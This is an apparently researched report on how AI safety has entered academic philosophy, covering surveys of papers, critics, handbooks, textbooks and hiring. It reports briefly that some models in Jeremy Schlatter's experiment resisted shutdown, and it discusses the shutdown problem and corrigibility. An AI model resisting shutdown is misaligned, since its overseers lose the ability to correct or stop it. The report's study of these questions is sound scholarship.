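They prefer bridging, though they accept that well-researched confrontation can expose hidden assumptions. Coexistence is more peaceful, but they think it leads people to reinvent the other group's ideas.

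Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers, collected by 9 July 2025, to find problems that researchers in both fields could work on. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of AIES (833) and FAccT (937) since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so the safety papers probably include some philosophy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts and safety papers about a single application, such as electrical grids.

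The two researchers worked from titles and abstracts. They first used software to compare the vocabulary of the ethics and safety papers and to group the papers by topic. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were typical of the ethics papers, while "catastrophic" and "backdoor" were typical of the safety papers. The researchers then listed specific risks (60 for ethics and 56 for safety) and remedies (79 and 70). One of them went through the papers in random order and gave each up to three categories, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists combined. An ethics paper given a safety category, or a safety paper given an ethics category, was evidence of overlap.

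They highlight seven overlapping kinds of risk:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- lack of transparency about data
- changes in the data that a system meets after training
- malicious use

They found the overlap in remedies perhaps most striking in work on learning human values and preferences. Both fields also work on auditing, privacy and defences against misuse.

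Ethicists and safety researchers can study the same topic with different aims and methods. When software refuses a loan, an ethicist typically wants an explanation that the applicant can use to appeal, whereas a safety researcher wants to know what happened inside the model so that engineers can prevent another failure. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, a method almost completely absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which none of the ethics papers did.

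Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each abstract into numbers that represent its meaning. By this measure, safety and ethics abstracts have become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warn that some of the recent convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write their abstracts.

Only one person assigned the categories, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have found the same overlaps. That person had also co-written a paper in favour of bridging, although shuffling the papers and categories should have reduced some kinds of bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside funding, moral worldviews and disagreements that might be impossible to resolve, any of which could be the real cause of the dispute. The ethics half also omits philosophy journals. The study therefore gives good reason to think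 that the fields share problems, but little evidence on whether their philosophers could agree on solutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still list as an open question whether one framework can cover both present bias and future loss of control.

### Alice Crary's objection

Some philosophers don't want to connect AI safety with digital ethics. Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School for Social Research, gave a public lecture on AI in Dublin on 2 October 2025, which UCD (2025) advertised. According to the abstract in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Dublin annual lectures*, longtermists become "complicit in serious harms" by adding to the hype about artificial general intelligence.

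In her April talk in Delft, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) traces longtermism to Silicon Valley transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped technology would free people from disease, ageing and ordinary human limits. In her account, Bostrom turned their ideas into respectable analytic philosophy, and rich technologists paid for institutes that gave the ideas more authority. She says the Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Elon Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

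Crary also thinks longtermism is bad moral philosophy. If total wellbeing is what matters, a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable can be better than a smaller one whose lives are good. She argues that adding up wellbeing also hides injustices that people can recognise only if they know the history of the institutions involved. She recommends resisting longtermism by keeping private money out of education, journalism and politics, and by protecting the humanities and social sciences.

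Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies to a similar attack by Torres, who groups longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements under that acronym. It argues that analytic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments, so Torres may really be objecting to analytic ethics. This wouldn't trouble Crary much, since she does object to abstract methods in ethics.

A better reply is that fear of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. Extinction would kill everyone alive today, which is reason enough to fear it on almost any moral view. Crary says that AI safety addresses "only" the existential risk from a rogue machine, but much of the philosophers' work, such as the tests of lie detectors, would also be useful against smaller harms. Some philosophers who write about AI safety, such as Thorstad, are critics of longtermism.

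Crary also doubts that language models will become agents, because an agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. An AI system could do great damage without meeting that standard. Some of the models in Jeremy Schlatter's experiment resisted shutdown, whether or not they could reflect on their reasons. Crary's point about money is stronger, because philosophers' early work on AI safety depended heavily on a few donors.

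### The critical AI safety workshop

PhilEvents' *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is scheduled for 1 and 2 October 2026 in Copenhagen, and lists three organisers from the University of Copenhagen and one from Amsterdam. Their call for papers complains that experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ so much "as to be meaningless", that definitions of artificial general intelligence vary, and that researchers still publish on forums without peer review. The organisers also ask whether AI safety is an ideology, and whose future the field is protecting when most of the people at its centre are privileged, white, male and Western.

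The University of Copenhagen programme divides the 17 talks into six sessions.

| Session | Talks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism and the object of AI safety | 3 | Mariana Lins Costa on anthropomorphism in safety evaluations |
| Philosophy, goals and critical AI safety | 3 | Asher Kessler on waiting for a pause in AI |
| AI risks and agency | 3 | Sun Yizhou on outsourcing thought to machines |
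| Power, infrastructure and political economy | 3 | Lukas Meier on the data company Palantir |
| Epistemic community and governance | 3 | Luca Neuperti on how LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discuss AI |
| Technical approaches and tools | 2 | Yevhenii Osadchuk on a platform for exploring research in both ethics and safety |

Mollie Gleiberman was the third keynote speaker, alongside Shazeda Ahmed and Adam Becker. In a working paper from the University of Antwerp, she calls effective altruism "an ideological and interest-driven project" whose main aim is to steer research and policy on new technologies. Gleiberman, Crary and Torres had all been on the programme of NSSR's *How not to build a bunker* (2024), an event at the New School. The critics are evidently a fairly small network too, with much less money. The workshop's grant was 66,000 Danish kroner, or about $10,000, according to the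 Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026). That is less than a hundredth of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant for the philosophy fellowship and related prizes.

Philosophers who work on AI safety, including Thornley and Thorstad, have made some of the same criticisms of its formal methods. Publishing in philosophy journals also partly addresses the complaint about peer review. Other charges prove less than the organisers suggest. Widely differing estimates show that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, but that is no reason to treat it as negligible. The social background of a field's members can explain why they overlook certain problems, but critics still have to show what is wrong with their arguments.

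### Citations, co-authors and jobs

The best evidence on whether the two groups publish together comes from Roytburg and Miller, but it covers machine learning rather than philosophy. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one group. If the two groups chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent, leaving aside authors whose work uses terms from both fields.

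Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between the groups depend on a few well-connected people, but their own comparison weakens this claim. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the figure was still 86 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from the structure of the network. Of these authors, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields, which suggests a good deal of shared vocabulary, even if the two groups rarely work together.

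Philosophers seem to work across digital ethics and AI safety somewhat more, though the examples here are prominent people who may not be typical. Gabriel and Seth Lazar both write about fairness to the people a system affects and about the alignment of advanced systems, and they helped write the preprint on contractualism. Kate Vredenburgh, who, according to Pattison, works on algorithmic opacity and the right to explanation, wrote one of the four commentaries on *AI Survival Stories*.

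Neither large study measured citations. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed only titles and abstracts. Philosophers who write about the divide cite both sides. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, cites both Bostrom and an article in which Lazar and Alondra Nelson ask on whose terms AI should be safe. Crary also cites Bostrom, to attack him. An author who proves theorems about shutting down AI systems has much less reason to read work on biased lending, and may never cite it.

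AI safety philosophers and digital ethicists compete for jobs, since most of the AI posts advertised in autumn 2026 were broad enough for either group to apply. More specialised posts, such as the University of Toronto's 2025 postdoc on algorithm bias, which paid about $60,000 a year for up to three years, favour digital ethicists. But digital ethicists trained in the older philosophy of technology may gain less from the demand, since only about one AI ad in seven mentions their field.

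## Has AI safety entered encyclopedias, handbooks and courses?

Philosophy's reference works now cover AI safety, but usually as one topic within the ethics of AI. Only survey articles and a few textbooks discuss it at much greater length.

Reference works are a sign of acceptance because editors usually commission them once they think a subject is settled enough to teach. A handbook editor has to decide what students will expect to find in the book, while a journal editor who accepts a paper on the shutdown problem is judging only that paper. Reference works also influence later research, since many students read an encyclopedia article before anything else. But editors invite most of the authors, so one person's view of a young field can easily become the standard one.

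### Four research directions

D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's 2025 survey in *Philosophy Compass* covers four directions in AI safety where they think philosophers have contributed most or could contribute most. Researchers in ethical AI try to give AI systems human goals, values and ethical principles. Those working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that have become much more capable than their designers. The other two directions are interpretability, which means making models understandable, and corrigibility, which means keeping systems open to correction and shutdown.

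Philosophers have worked on some of these topics much more than others. Gabriel's work on fair principles belongs to ethical AI, Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of lie detectors to interpretability, and Thornley's theorems to corrigibility. Scalable oversight seems to have attracted the least interest. None of the 22 titles in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* is obviously about it.

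That is a little surprising, because epistemologists have long asked how a layperson can tell which experts to trust. Someone who has to approve a 300-page AI-written proof she can't follow has the same problem. She could ask another AI system to look for mistakes, but then she would need a reason to trust that system.

D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, both former fellows of the Center for AI Safety, also co-wrote the journal's 2024 survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. Philosophers who learn about the field from *Philosophy Compass* therefore learn about it largely from people the Center supported. The authors chose the four directions themselves, though referees checked the surveys.

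### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online encyclopedia written by specialists, is probably the most widely used reference work in philosophy. Vincent Müller wrote its entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. The table compares Müller's (2019) online draft, *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, with the version the encyclopedia published in 2020 and the 2026 revision.

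| Version | Heading | Position | Separate heading on control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 3 October 2019 | Singularity | A main section of its own | Yes |
| Published, 30 April 2020 | Singularity | Last of ten main debates | Yes |
| Revised, 27 March 2026 | Superintelligence & Existential Risk | Eighth of ten main debates | No |

By this crude measure, AI safety is no more prominent in the encyclopedia than it was in 2020. It is still the subject of one debate in ten, and the problem of controlling a superintelligent system no longer has its own heading. AI safety moved up from last place only because Müller now puts society and policy at the end.

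The content changed more. In the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller complained that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind the singularity in detail. He relied heavily on books by Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He ended the section by describing two kinds of opponent, who would both say that we need an ethics for the "small" problems of existing AI more than we need one for extinction.

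In the 2026 version of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller drops those opponents and writes that the discussion "has moved to the mainstream". He cites what appear to be five of the 22 papers in the AI safety issue, by Thorstad, Gallow, D'Alessandro, Kasirzadeh, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Gallow's paper was cited in philosophy's main encyclopedia less than three years after he posted the draft in June 2023. None of the works cited in the section looks like a forum post. A student who started with Müller's section would see Eliezer Yudkowsky cited as the co-author of a book, and might never learn that much of the debate took place on LessWrong.

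Müller's account of control also changed. In 2020 he distinguished the narrow problem of how people can stay in control of a superintelligent system from the wider problem of how to make sure AI turns out well by human standards. He illustrated the wider problem with King Midas, who regretted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

In 2026 he writes that people could hardly control such a system once it was in use, so most of the discussion is about giving it the right values during design. If those values stay stable, nobody needs to control it further. Philosophers can then ask what values are, which ones to choose and how to recognise them.

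The condition that the values stay stable is important. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an AI to preserve its goals. Designers might also choose the wrong values at the start. Corrigibility is meant to help in both cases, because people could switch off a corrigible system and try again. Müller mentions neither corrigibility nor the shutdown problem in this section, although decision theorists have written more about shutdown than about almost any other AI safety topic.

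Müller also separates AI safety from AI ethics, calling technical safety a very important task that is closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it. He gives several reasons for not treating AI ethics as entirely about risk, including that some moral considerations have nothing to do with consequences and that some harms have already happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept most of this, but their definition leaves room for moral philosophy within AI safety, whereas a reader of Müller's introduction might think the field is purely engineering.

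Müller alone wrote the entry, and he takes part in the debate it covers. He cites his own criticism of the argument for existential risk. Leonard Dung, who commented on the revision, is an author of two works cited in the section, one of which opposes Müller's view. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and Müller presents both sides.

His entry is better evidence that the editors considered AI important than that philosophers agreed about it. In 2020 he wrote that the field had few established issues, so he had to "propose an ordering where little order exists". Six years later he thought his ordering had held up reasonably well, but that AI ethics probably still lacked an agreed scope, method and canon.

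The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't seem to have an entry on AI safety or alignment. Its *New in this Archive* page lists 14 new entries from 23 March to 20 June 2026, and its *What's New* page lists another 17 from 17 August to 18 November. Of these 31, only Claus Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, is about AI. Neither page covers most of the summer or includes entries still being written, so one on AI safety may have been published in those months or be in progress.

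### Other encyclopedias and handbooks

Encyclopedia articles about AI can go out of date quickly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm, has a section called "Singularity and Value Alignment". Gordon and Nyholm sort the main issues into three periods: biased software and privacy in the early 21st century, AI governance from the 2040s, and the singularity and space colonisation from 2100. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, about two decades before the period they give for AI governance.

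In a rare case of forum users helping with a reference work, readers of the Alignment Forum thread *The ethics of AI for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggested sources for an entry in that encyclopedia. One reader recommended articles that trace worries about AI back to 1863. He also proposed his own paper on superintelligence and astronomical suffering, admitting that its importance was "a subjective question". The entry's author was free to ignore these suggestions, so the thread doesn't show whether they influenced the entry.

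Handbooks give a better idea of how much space editors think AI safety deserves. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiley, 2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, is the clearest case. It gives five of its 29 chapters (17 per cent) to alignment, control and AI risks. The book belongs to a series for students that also covers metaphysics, epistemology and philosophy of mind.

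Vincent Conitzer asks in his chapter what aligning humans with ants would look like. Kasirzadeh and Roman Yampolskiy discuss whether alignment would guarantee control over AI. Olle Häggström and Müller write on whether AI ethics and AI safety are "friends or foes", so the dispute between the two fields has become a teaching topic.

The editors went outside philosophy for much of this section. Conitzer is mainly a computer scientist, though he also has a philosophy post at Oxford. Häggström and Yampolskiy aren't philosophers, but both had spoken on safety at the Gothenburg conference in 2021, so the editors relied partly on people who were discussing the subject with philosophers before ChatGPT was released. None of the five was a fellow of the Center for AI Safety.

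Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, roughly half of the book would count as AI safety. The definition would include the chapters on unfair algorithms, privacy, deepfakes and environmental damage, but not the one on whether AI can be creative.

The *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* also has a chapter on alignment, by Gabriel and Ghazavi, subtitled "from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety". The chapter opens with the fear that an AI system might turn against its operators, and with questions about how AI affects human identity and relationships. A reader who consults the handbook about privacy or bias could also learn about alignment.

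Müller's 2026 entry lists nine handbooks and surveys of AI ethics published since 2023, none of them devoted to AI safety. They include an Oxford handbook on AI governance and a Cambridge one on law, ethics and policy.

### Two textbooks

Two recent textbooks teach quite different versions of the subject. One is Travis LaCroix's 354-page *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025), which leaves the control of superintelligence to an appendix. Nyrup writes in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that LaCroix wants to rescue alignment from its association with superintelligence and connect it with the harms AI is already causing.

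LaCroix models alignment on what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a client, lets an agent, such as a lawyer, act on his behalf, and the agent may not do what he would want. In LaCroix's version, a person delegates a task to an AI system, and things can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan:

- **Objectives.** The software may pursue a poor substitute for what the bank wants. It might favour people who resemble past borrowers, for example, instead of people who will repay.
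- **Information.** The bank may not know how the software reaches its decisions.
- **Principals.** Several people may have a stake in the decisions but want different things or know different amounts. The bank wants profit, while a regulator wants fair lending.

This covers bias, opacity and privacy without any claim about what an AI system values. Nyrup finds the first part convincing but has doubts about the other two. A lawyer usually knows more about her own work than her client does, which is why the client has trouble checking it. An AI system may have no such knowledge of itself, so the comparison could encourage people to think of the system as human.

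Nyrup also thinks that LaCroix stretches the third part too far. The death of a child in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips is a terrible injustice, but the child never delegated anything to an AI system. Part of the injustice is that nobody gave her a say. Nyrup would reserve the name "value alignment problem" for badly chosen objectives. His worry resembles the complaint about "AI safety" that a term covering every harm no longer identifies any particular problem.

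Nyrup still recommends the book warmly, especially to teachers. Humphreys (2026) also reviewed it in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, so it has had some attention from philosophers outside AI safety.

The Center for AI Safety offers the other textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, along with an online course. Dan Hendrycks wrote it as a non-technical introduction to how AI works, why many experts fear severe risks to society, and what society can do about them. Large-scale risk is its main subject, whereas LaCroix leaves superintelligence to the end. Hendrycks also spends a good deal of space on machine learning, including deep learning and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training. A philosophy lecturer might use some chapters but would need other readings for the philosophical arguments.

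The Center exists to reduce risks from AI, so its textbook is evidence of what the Center wants students to learn. LaCroix's publisher, Broadview, sells textbooks to philosophy departments and presumably expected some of them to want one on alignment.

### Courses and student demand

Much of the teaching seems to be for computer science students. LaCroix's book grew out of a mandatory course for computer science undergraduates, and Nyrup teaches mandatory philosophy and ethics courses to computer science undergraduates at Aarhus. Embedded EthiCS, the programme whose postdoc ad mentioned AI safety, also teaches computer science students. High enrolment in a compulsory course reflects what the university thinks students need, and may not reflect student interest.

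Some universities also offer entire degrees in AI ethics. Cambridge has a master's in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, and Edinburgh has one in data and AI ethics, according to the notes on contributors in the book by Nyholm and colleagues. Claire Benn, who leads the Cambridge course, also helped edit the *Philosophical Studies* collection on normative theory and AI. Neither degree has "safety" in its name, though either could include alignment.

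Reading lists for philosophy courses on AI safety are hard to compare because many universities keep them on pages that only their own students can open, so it is unclear how many courses have a unit on safety, which texts they share, or how often lecturers assign forum posts. Course titles wouldn't be enough to tell, since a course called "Philosophy of AI" might include one week on Bostrom or none.

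The evidence of student demand is thin. The second-hand report in a comment on Lassiter's job market study concerns only one British department, and students who ask for a course on philosophy and AI may be more interested in whether chatbots are conscious than in AI safety.

Hiring could also influence which courses are taught. Another commenter, who regretted the boom in AI jobs, pointed out that the people now being hired will train students in their own specialism, so even a short fad could change philosophical research for a long time. In autumn 2026, departments were hiring mostly in the ethics of AI or in philosophy of AI generally.

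## Is the growth a bandwagon, and is the work good?

Hiring in the philosophy of AI is partly a bandwagon, and some philosophers openly advise others to join it. The growth of AI safety research is harder to explain this way, because very few jobs call for it and many philosophers who have published on it have kept working on it. The quality of the work is less clear. A few papers have held up well when tested later, but most have not yet been tested.

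Critics make four complaints: philosophers write about AI to advance their careers, they don't know enough about the technology, they repeat forum posts or one another, and hiring in AI leaves fewer jobs for other fields. People often treat these as one complaint, but each could be true without the others, since someone who writes about AI to get a job can still write an excellent paper.

### Writing about AI to get a job

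In June 2026 a commenter on Lassiter's job market study, using the name "adjunct US", advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI by publishing enough on it to list it on an application, then going back to whatever they prefer once hired. This is one anonymous opinion, and it doesn't show how many job-seekers do this.

Catherine Stinson, who works on AI, gave similar advice under her own name in a 2026 comment on a Daily Nous thread that seems to date from autumn 2023. She says many job ads describe what the administration wants more than what the department wants, so she tells graduating students to get one line about AI on their CVs and apply anyway. She adds that AI does raise plenty of interesting questions.

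In the same thread, Nick Byrd said he got a tenure-track job whose ad listed the ethics of AI as one of several possible research areas. He had no publications on AI when he applied and still had none when he commented, although he was teaching some of the topics. He suggested that some departments have to mention AI to get a new post approved.

Administrators seem to be behind much of the demand. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, says he has never seen one area dominate hiring like this (Palmer 2026, *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*). He says many departments struggle to get posts approved, so they look for something that will excite the administration.

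Washington University in St. Louis is an example of hiring initiated by university leaders. *AI faculty search underway* (2026) describes the provost's plan to recruit more than 30 people across seven schools in three years, and says over 500 had already applied. One of the search's four themes is human values, creative practice and AI. The announcement doesn't mention philosophy, but a philosopher who wanted one of these posts would need to work on AI.

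Ian Olasov complained in the older thread that departments were reacting to AI news by making commitments that could last decades. Marc Champagne replied that if AI is about to change very quickly, it would be unwise to spread the hiring over decades. When they wrote, PhilJobs had listed a little over 20 AI jobs that season. Departments are still hiring three years later, so the trend is more than a reaction to one autumn's headlines.

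The complaint about careers applies poorly to AI safety, because so few job ads mention the field that a philosopher who cared only about getting hired would do better to write on the ethics of AI. Donors did give philosophers a financial reason to take up AI safety, but a seven-month fellowship is worth much less than a permanent job.

Bad incentives can still lower the quality of the work. Someone who only needs a paper for their CV has little reason to spend a year learning how language models work. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* cites an *Atlantic* article by Lila Shroff, who reports that some experts fear a "rush of low-quality work".

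### Do philosophers know enough about AI?

Leiter predicts that a lack of expertise will lead to weak appointments, but Meyvis disputes this. The reader whose email prompted the 2023 thread was also worried about refereeing. Top journals were asking a friend of theirs, who had no experience of AI, to referee papers on it. If neither the author nor the referee understands the technology, a journal could easily publish a basic mistake.

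Emily Sullivan, who had been editing AI submissions in the philosophy of science for about three and a half years, replied that she insists on qualified referees and had found them no harder to get than in several other subfields. An editor would be unlikely to admit publicly to using unqualified referees, but Sullivan does know who refereed the papers.

Stinson's experience suggests that there was a shortage of qualified referees and that it has eased. For several years she prioritized refereeing AI papers because she knew few others were qualified, and by 2026 there seemed to be many more. But she and Sullivan were both talking about AI in general. A paper on the shutdown problem needs a referee who also knows decision theory, and there are probably fewer of those.

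How much technical knowledge an author needs depends on the claim. Bales could ask, without knowing how models are trained, what it would mean for humanity to lose power, but Levinstein and Herrmann had to run experiments to show that lie detectors fail. The riskiest papers, such as Goldstein and Robinson's proposal about rewarding button presses, are those that draw conclusions about real systems from philosophical assumptions alone.

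Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher in the 2023 thread, wondered why universities look only to new hires for expertise in AI, when they could give ethicists they already employ research leave to learn the subject. An anonymous commenter pointed out that administrations at some state colleges won't pay for a new post if existing staff can cover the topic. A department that wants to grow therefore has a reason not to retrain anyone.

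Companies may also be hiring the people who know the most. Cameron Buckner, who holds a chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida, told Palmer that half of his friends in the field had gone to big technology companies. That is presumably a loose estimate, but if it is roughly right, universities are trying to fill more posts from a group that keeps losing experienced members.

Stinson also warns that when an unpopular area becomes popular, people who are willing to exaggerate their expertise start to claim it as their specialty. A hiring committee with no AI specialist would find it hard to tell them from real experts.

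### Do they keep saying the same things?

Gwern made the clearest complaint that academic work was repeating forum arguments, in this case about shutdown-seeking AI. The complaint was at best half right, because nobody could point to an earlier detailed defence of the idea.

One criticism applies to philosophy as a whole. *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* (Downes 2026) quotes a post from Jonathan Weisberg's website claiming that a person with an AI system can produce, in a few hours, the kind of paper that makes up 95 per cent of what philosophers publish. The number is rhetorical, but if it is even roughly right, most papers follow a formula.

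A. B. Jimenez-Cordero describes that formula in a comment on Leiter's blog. A philosopher takes a claim and tries one objection after another until one works, or invents a new variant of a theory and checks whether it avoids the old problems. Jimenez-Cordero thinks this is worth doing, because philosophers gradually learn which arguments fail and why, even if they never agree on which theory is true.

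Much of AI safety follows this pattern. Gallow, Sharadin, and Southan and his co-authors examine the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Thornley, Neth, Goldstein and Robinson, and Thorstad write about agents that can be switched off. These papers depend on one another because their arguments conflict. Neth attacks an earlier argument that a robot would let itself be switched off, and Thorstad questions an assumption in Thornley's theorem. An outsider might miss these disagreements and see a small group publishing the same paper several times.

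A better example of repetition would be two papers that reach the same conclusion by the same argument. The first ten results for "AI safety" in a February 2026 list from PhilArchive include three manuscripts that propose keeping people safe by giving AI systems rights or a place in the economy. P. A. Lopez wrote two of them, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein wrote the third. All three authors start from the idea that AI systems and people will otherwise end up in conflict. Such overlap may be more common in unreviewed work, where no referee can tell an author that someone else has had the same idea.

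Buckner thinks some repetition is useful. In 2023 he wrote that engineers were getting far ahead of philosophers, so even familiar philosophical lessons could be extremely helpful in a new context. The example of the forecaster who bets against his uncle rests on a simple point about belief, but an engineer might miss the weakness it reveals in lie detectors.

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) accuses philosophers of reviving a discredited theory, functionalism, because AI is fashionable. Functionalism, which Kaufman calls a "dead letter," holds that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, so a machine could in principle have mental states.

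This accusation is wrong about the history. One reply lists major work on functionalism from 1975 to 2016, and another cites a survey of philosophers in which it was the most popular view of the mind. Philosophers who apply functionalism to chatbots are mostly using a theory that many of them already accepted. Kaufman's main target, though, was philosophers who use AI in their research. Machine-written text could make repetitive papers much easier to produce, and Maximilian Noichl estimates in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) that 12 per cent of philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI.

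### What other fields lose

A commenter on Lassiter's study, writing as "Crantor of Soli", compared AI to a Walmart that puts a small town's family shops out of business. He said metaphysicians and ethicists used to apply for jobs in their own fields, but now they all have to apply for jobs with AI in the title.

Another commenter, Michel, had the impression "at a glance" that there had been more AI jobs this year than aesthetics jobs in the last ten years combined. He worried more about the lasting effect that even a few boom years would have on research. Michel Xhignesse wrote on Leiter's blog in August 2026 that aesthetics was disappearing from graduate education in the United States.

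In 2023 an anonymous "Applied Ethicist" argued that displacement would also hurt people outside philosophy. The commenter said that climate change, inequality and authoritarianism are bigger threats than AI, and that political philosophers are the ones trained to address inequality and authoritarianism. Kenny Easwaran replied that AI raises more kinds of philosophical question than climate change does, including questions about language, free will and consciousness. That explains why a philosophy department might prefer AI, but it doesn't show that AI is the more urgent problem.

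The job lists are consistent with displacement. PhilJobs ran about a fifth fewer ads for other fields over about four weeks in autumn 2026 than over a similar period in autumn 2024. But universities may have cut those posts anyway to save money.

Whether AI jobs displace jobs in other areas of philosophy depends on what departments would have got if they had not asked for someone in AI. The philosopher Shay Allen Logan said in 2023 that in many cases they would have got nothing, because his dean was far more receptive to AI than to almost any other part of philosophy. Thurow's account of administrations in 2026 fits this. In such cases, the AI job did not replace one in another area, such as aesthetics. But a department that could have hired in any area does give up a hire in another area when it chooses AI.

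The complaint about displacement is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about careers. If people follow the advice of "adjunct US" and return to metaphysics once they have a job, metaphysics loses much less than the job ads suggest.

Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, considers much of the activity "catch-up" with fields such as bioethics. He also warns that people can easily overestimate how much philosophy of AI there is, because new journals, prizes and research groups make news while work in older fields does not. His warning is a good one for impressions of the field's size, but it doesn't apply to a count of job ads.

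Another reply is that AI needs all of philosophy. A commenter called "Student Philosopher" wrote that there was still too little work on AI outside ethics, and that anyone who thinks the subject needs a Kant scholar or a metaphysician should become that person, even if hiring committees don't realise it yet. This advice is encouraging but risky for someone who needs a job, since most AI job ads in autumn 2026 were for the ethics of AI or philosophy of AI in general.

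### How bioethics settled down

Bioethics grew in a similar way, as the philosopher Regina Rini described in the 2023 thread. In the 1970s, organ transplants, in vitro fertilisation and early work on genes attracted media attention and worried people. Deans and departments quickly hired people to teach bioethics. For a while there were more jobs than specialists, and only some of those hired were fully qualified when they started.

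Fifty years later, Rini says, the boom in bioethics has ended, but the field has lasted. Most large departments expect to have at least one person who can teach it, philosophers begin training for it much earlier, and there are now more specialists than jobs. She expected the ethics of AI to follow the same course, with a shortage of specialists for about five years.

Some early bioethicists were as new to their subject as today's AI hires. Another commenter recalled that Norman Daniels wrote his dissertation on the history of non-Euclidean geometry, Don Marquis on scientific realism, and Dan Wikler on the philosophy of language. Daniels later developed an influential theory of justice in health care, and Marquis wrote one of the most widely discussed articles on abortion. Philosophers can evidently do important work outside the field of their dissertation, but these are the people everyone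 remembers, and nobody in the thread listed the weak appointments of the 1970s.

A third commenter noted that Wikler went straight from his PhD to a job in Wisconsin in the mid-1970s and had about six years to become an expert before his tenure decision. Philosophers moving into AI can take a postdoctoral post first, so they may start better prepared, but they also have to keep up with a technology that changes much faster than organ transplantation did.

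Shelley Tremain, who works on the philosophy of disability, rejects Rini's account as the story bioethicists like to tell. She argues that bioethics has always served eugenics, and that its dominance in Canadian departments is directly related to how few disabled philosophers they employ. One respondent objected that it is hard to see how every inquiry into fairness in medicine could be eugenics. But Tremain's point about jobs doesn't depend on her claim about eugenics. A new field can last and still keep others out, so its survival wouldn't answer the complaint about displacement.

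All of this comes from blog comments, some written from memory, and a proper history might give a different picture. Rini's prediction is about the ethics of AI. Even if she is right, a department with one person who teaches that subject may not think it needs anyone who works on alignment.

Importance alone doesn't keep a field growing either. David Wallace, a philosopher who considers nuclear war a more serious risk to civilisation than AI, suggested in the same thread that philosophers had already made most of the easy contributions on nuclear war, because the basic problem had hardly changed in sixty years. AI safety could also stop growing if philosophers finish with the shutdown problem and find nothing comparable to replace it.

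### Telling a fad from a lasting field

Philosophers have no agreed list of important open questions, as a former philosopher of science notes in Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026). Strong personalities, institutions or persistent donors can make certain questions seem important for a time, and other philosophers often decide afterwards that it was only fashion. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's taste would therefore help in judging whether the growth of AI safety research is a bandwagon and whether the work is good.

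One sign of whether the growth is a bandwagon is whether authors keep working on AI safety after their first paper. At least ten of the 22 first authors in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* have written or co-written other work on the subject that came out in 2024 or later.

| First author in the issue | Other work on AI safety | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Bales | *AI takeover and human disempowerment* | 2025 |
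| Cappelen | *AI Survival Stories* | 2025 |
| D'Alessandro | Survey of approaches to safety | 2025 |
| Gabriel | Preprint on contractualism | 2025 |
| Goldstein | *AI Survival Stories* | 2025 |
| Kasirzadeh | Comparison of ethics and safety papers | 2026 |
| Levinstein | Account of belief in language models | 2024 |
| Thornley | Papers on training agents to accept shutdown | 2025, 2026 |
| Thorstad | *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | 2026 |
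| Zhi-Xuan | Preprint on contractualism | 2025 |

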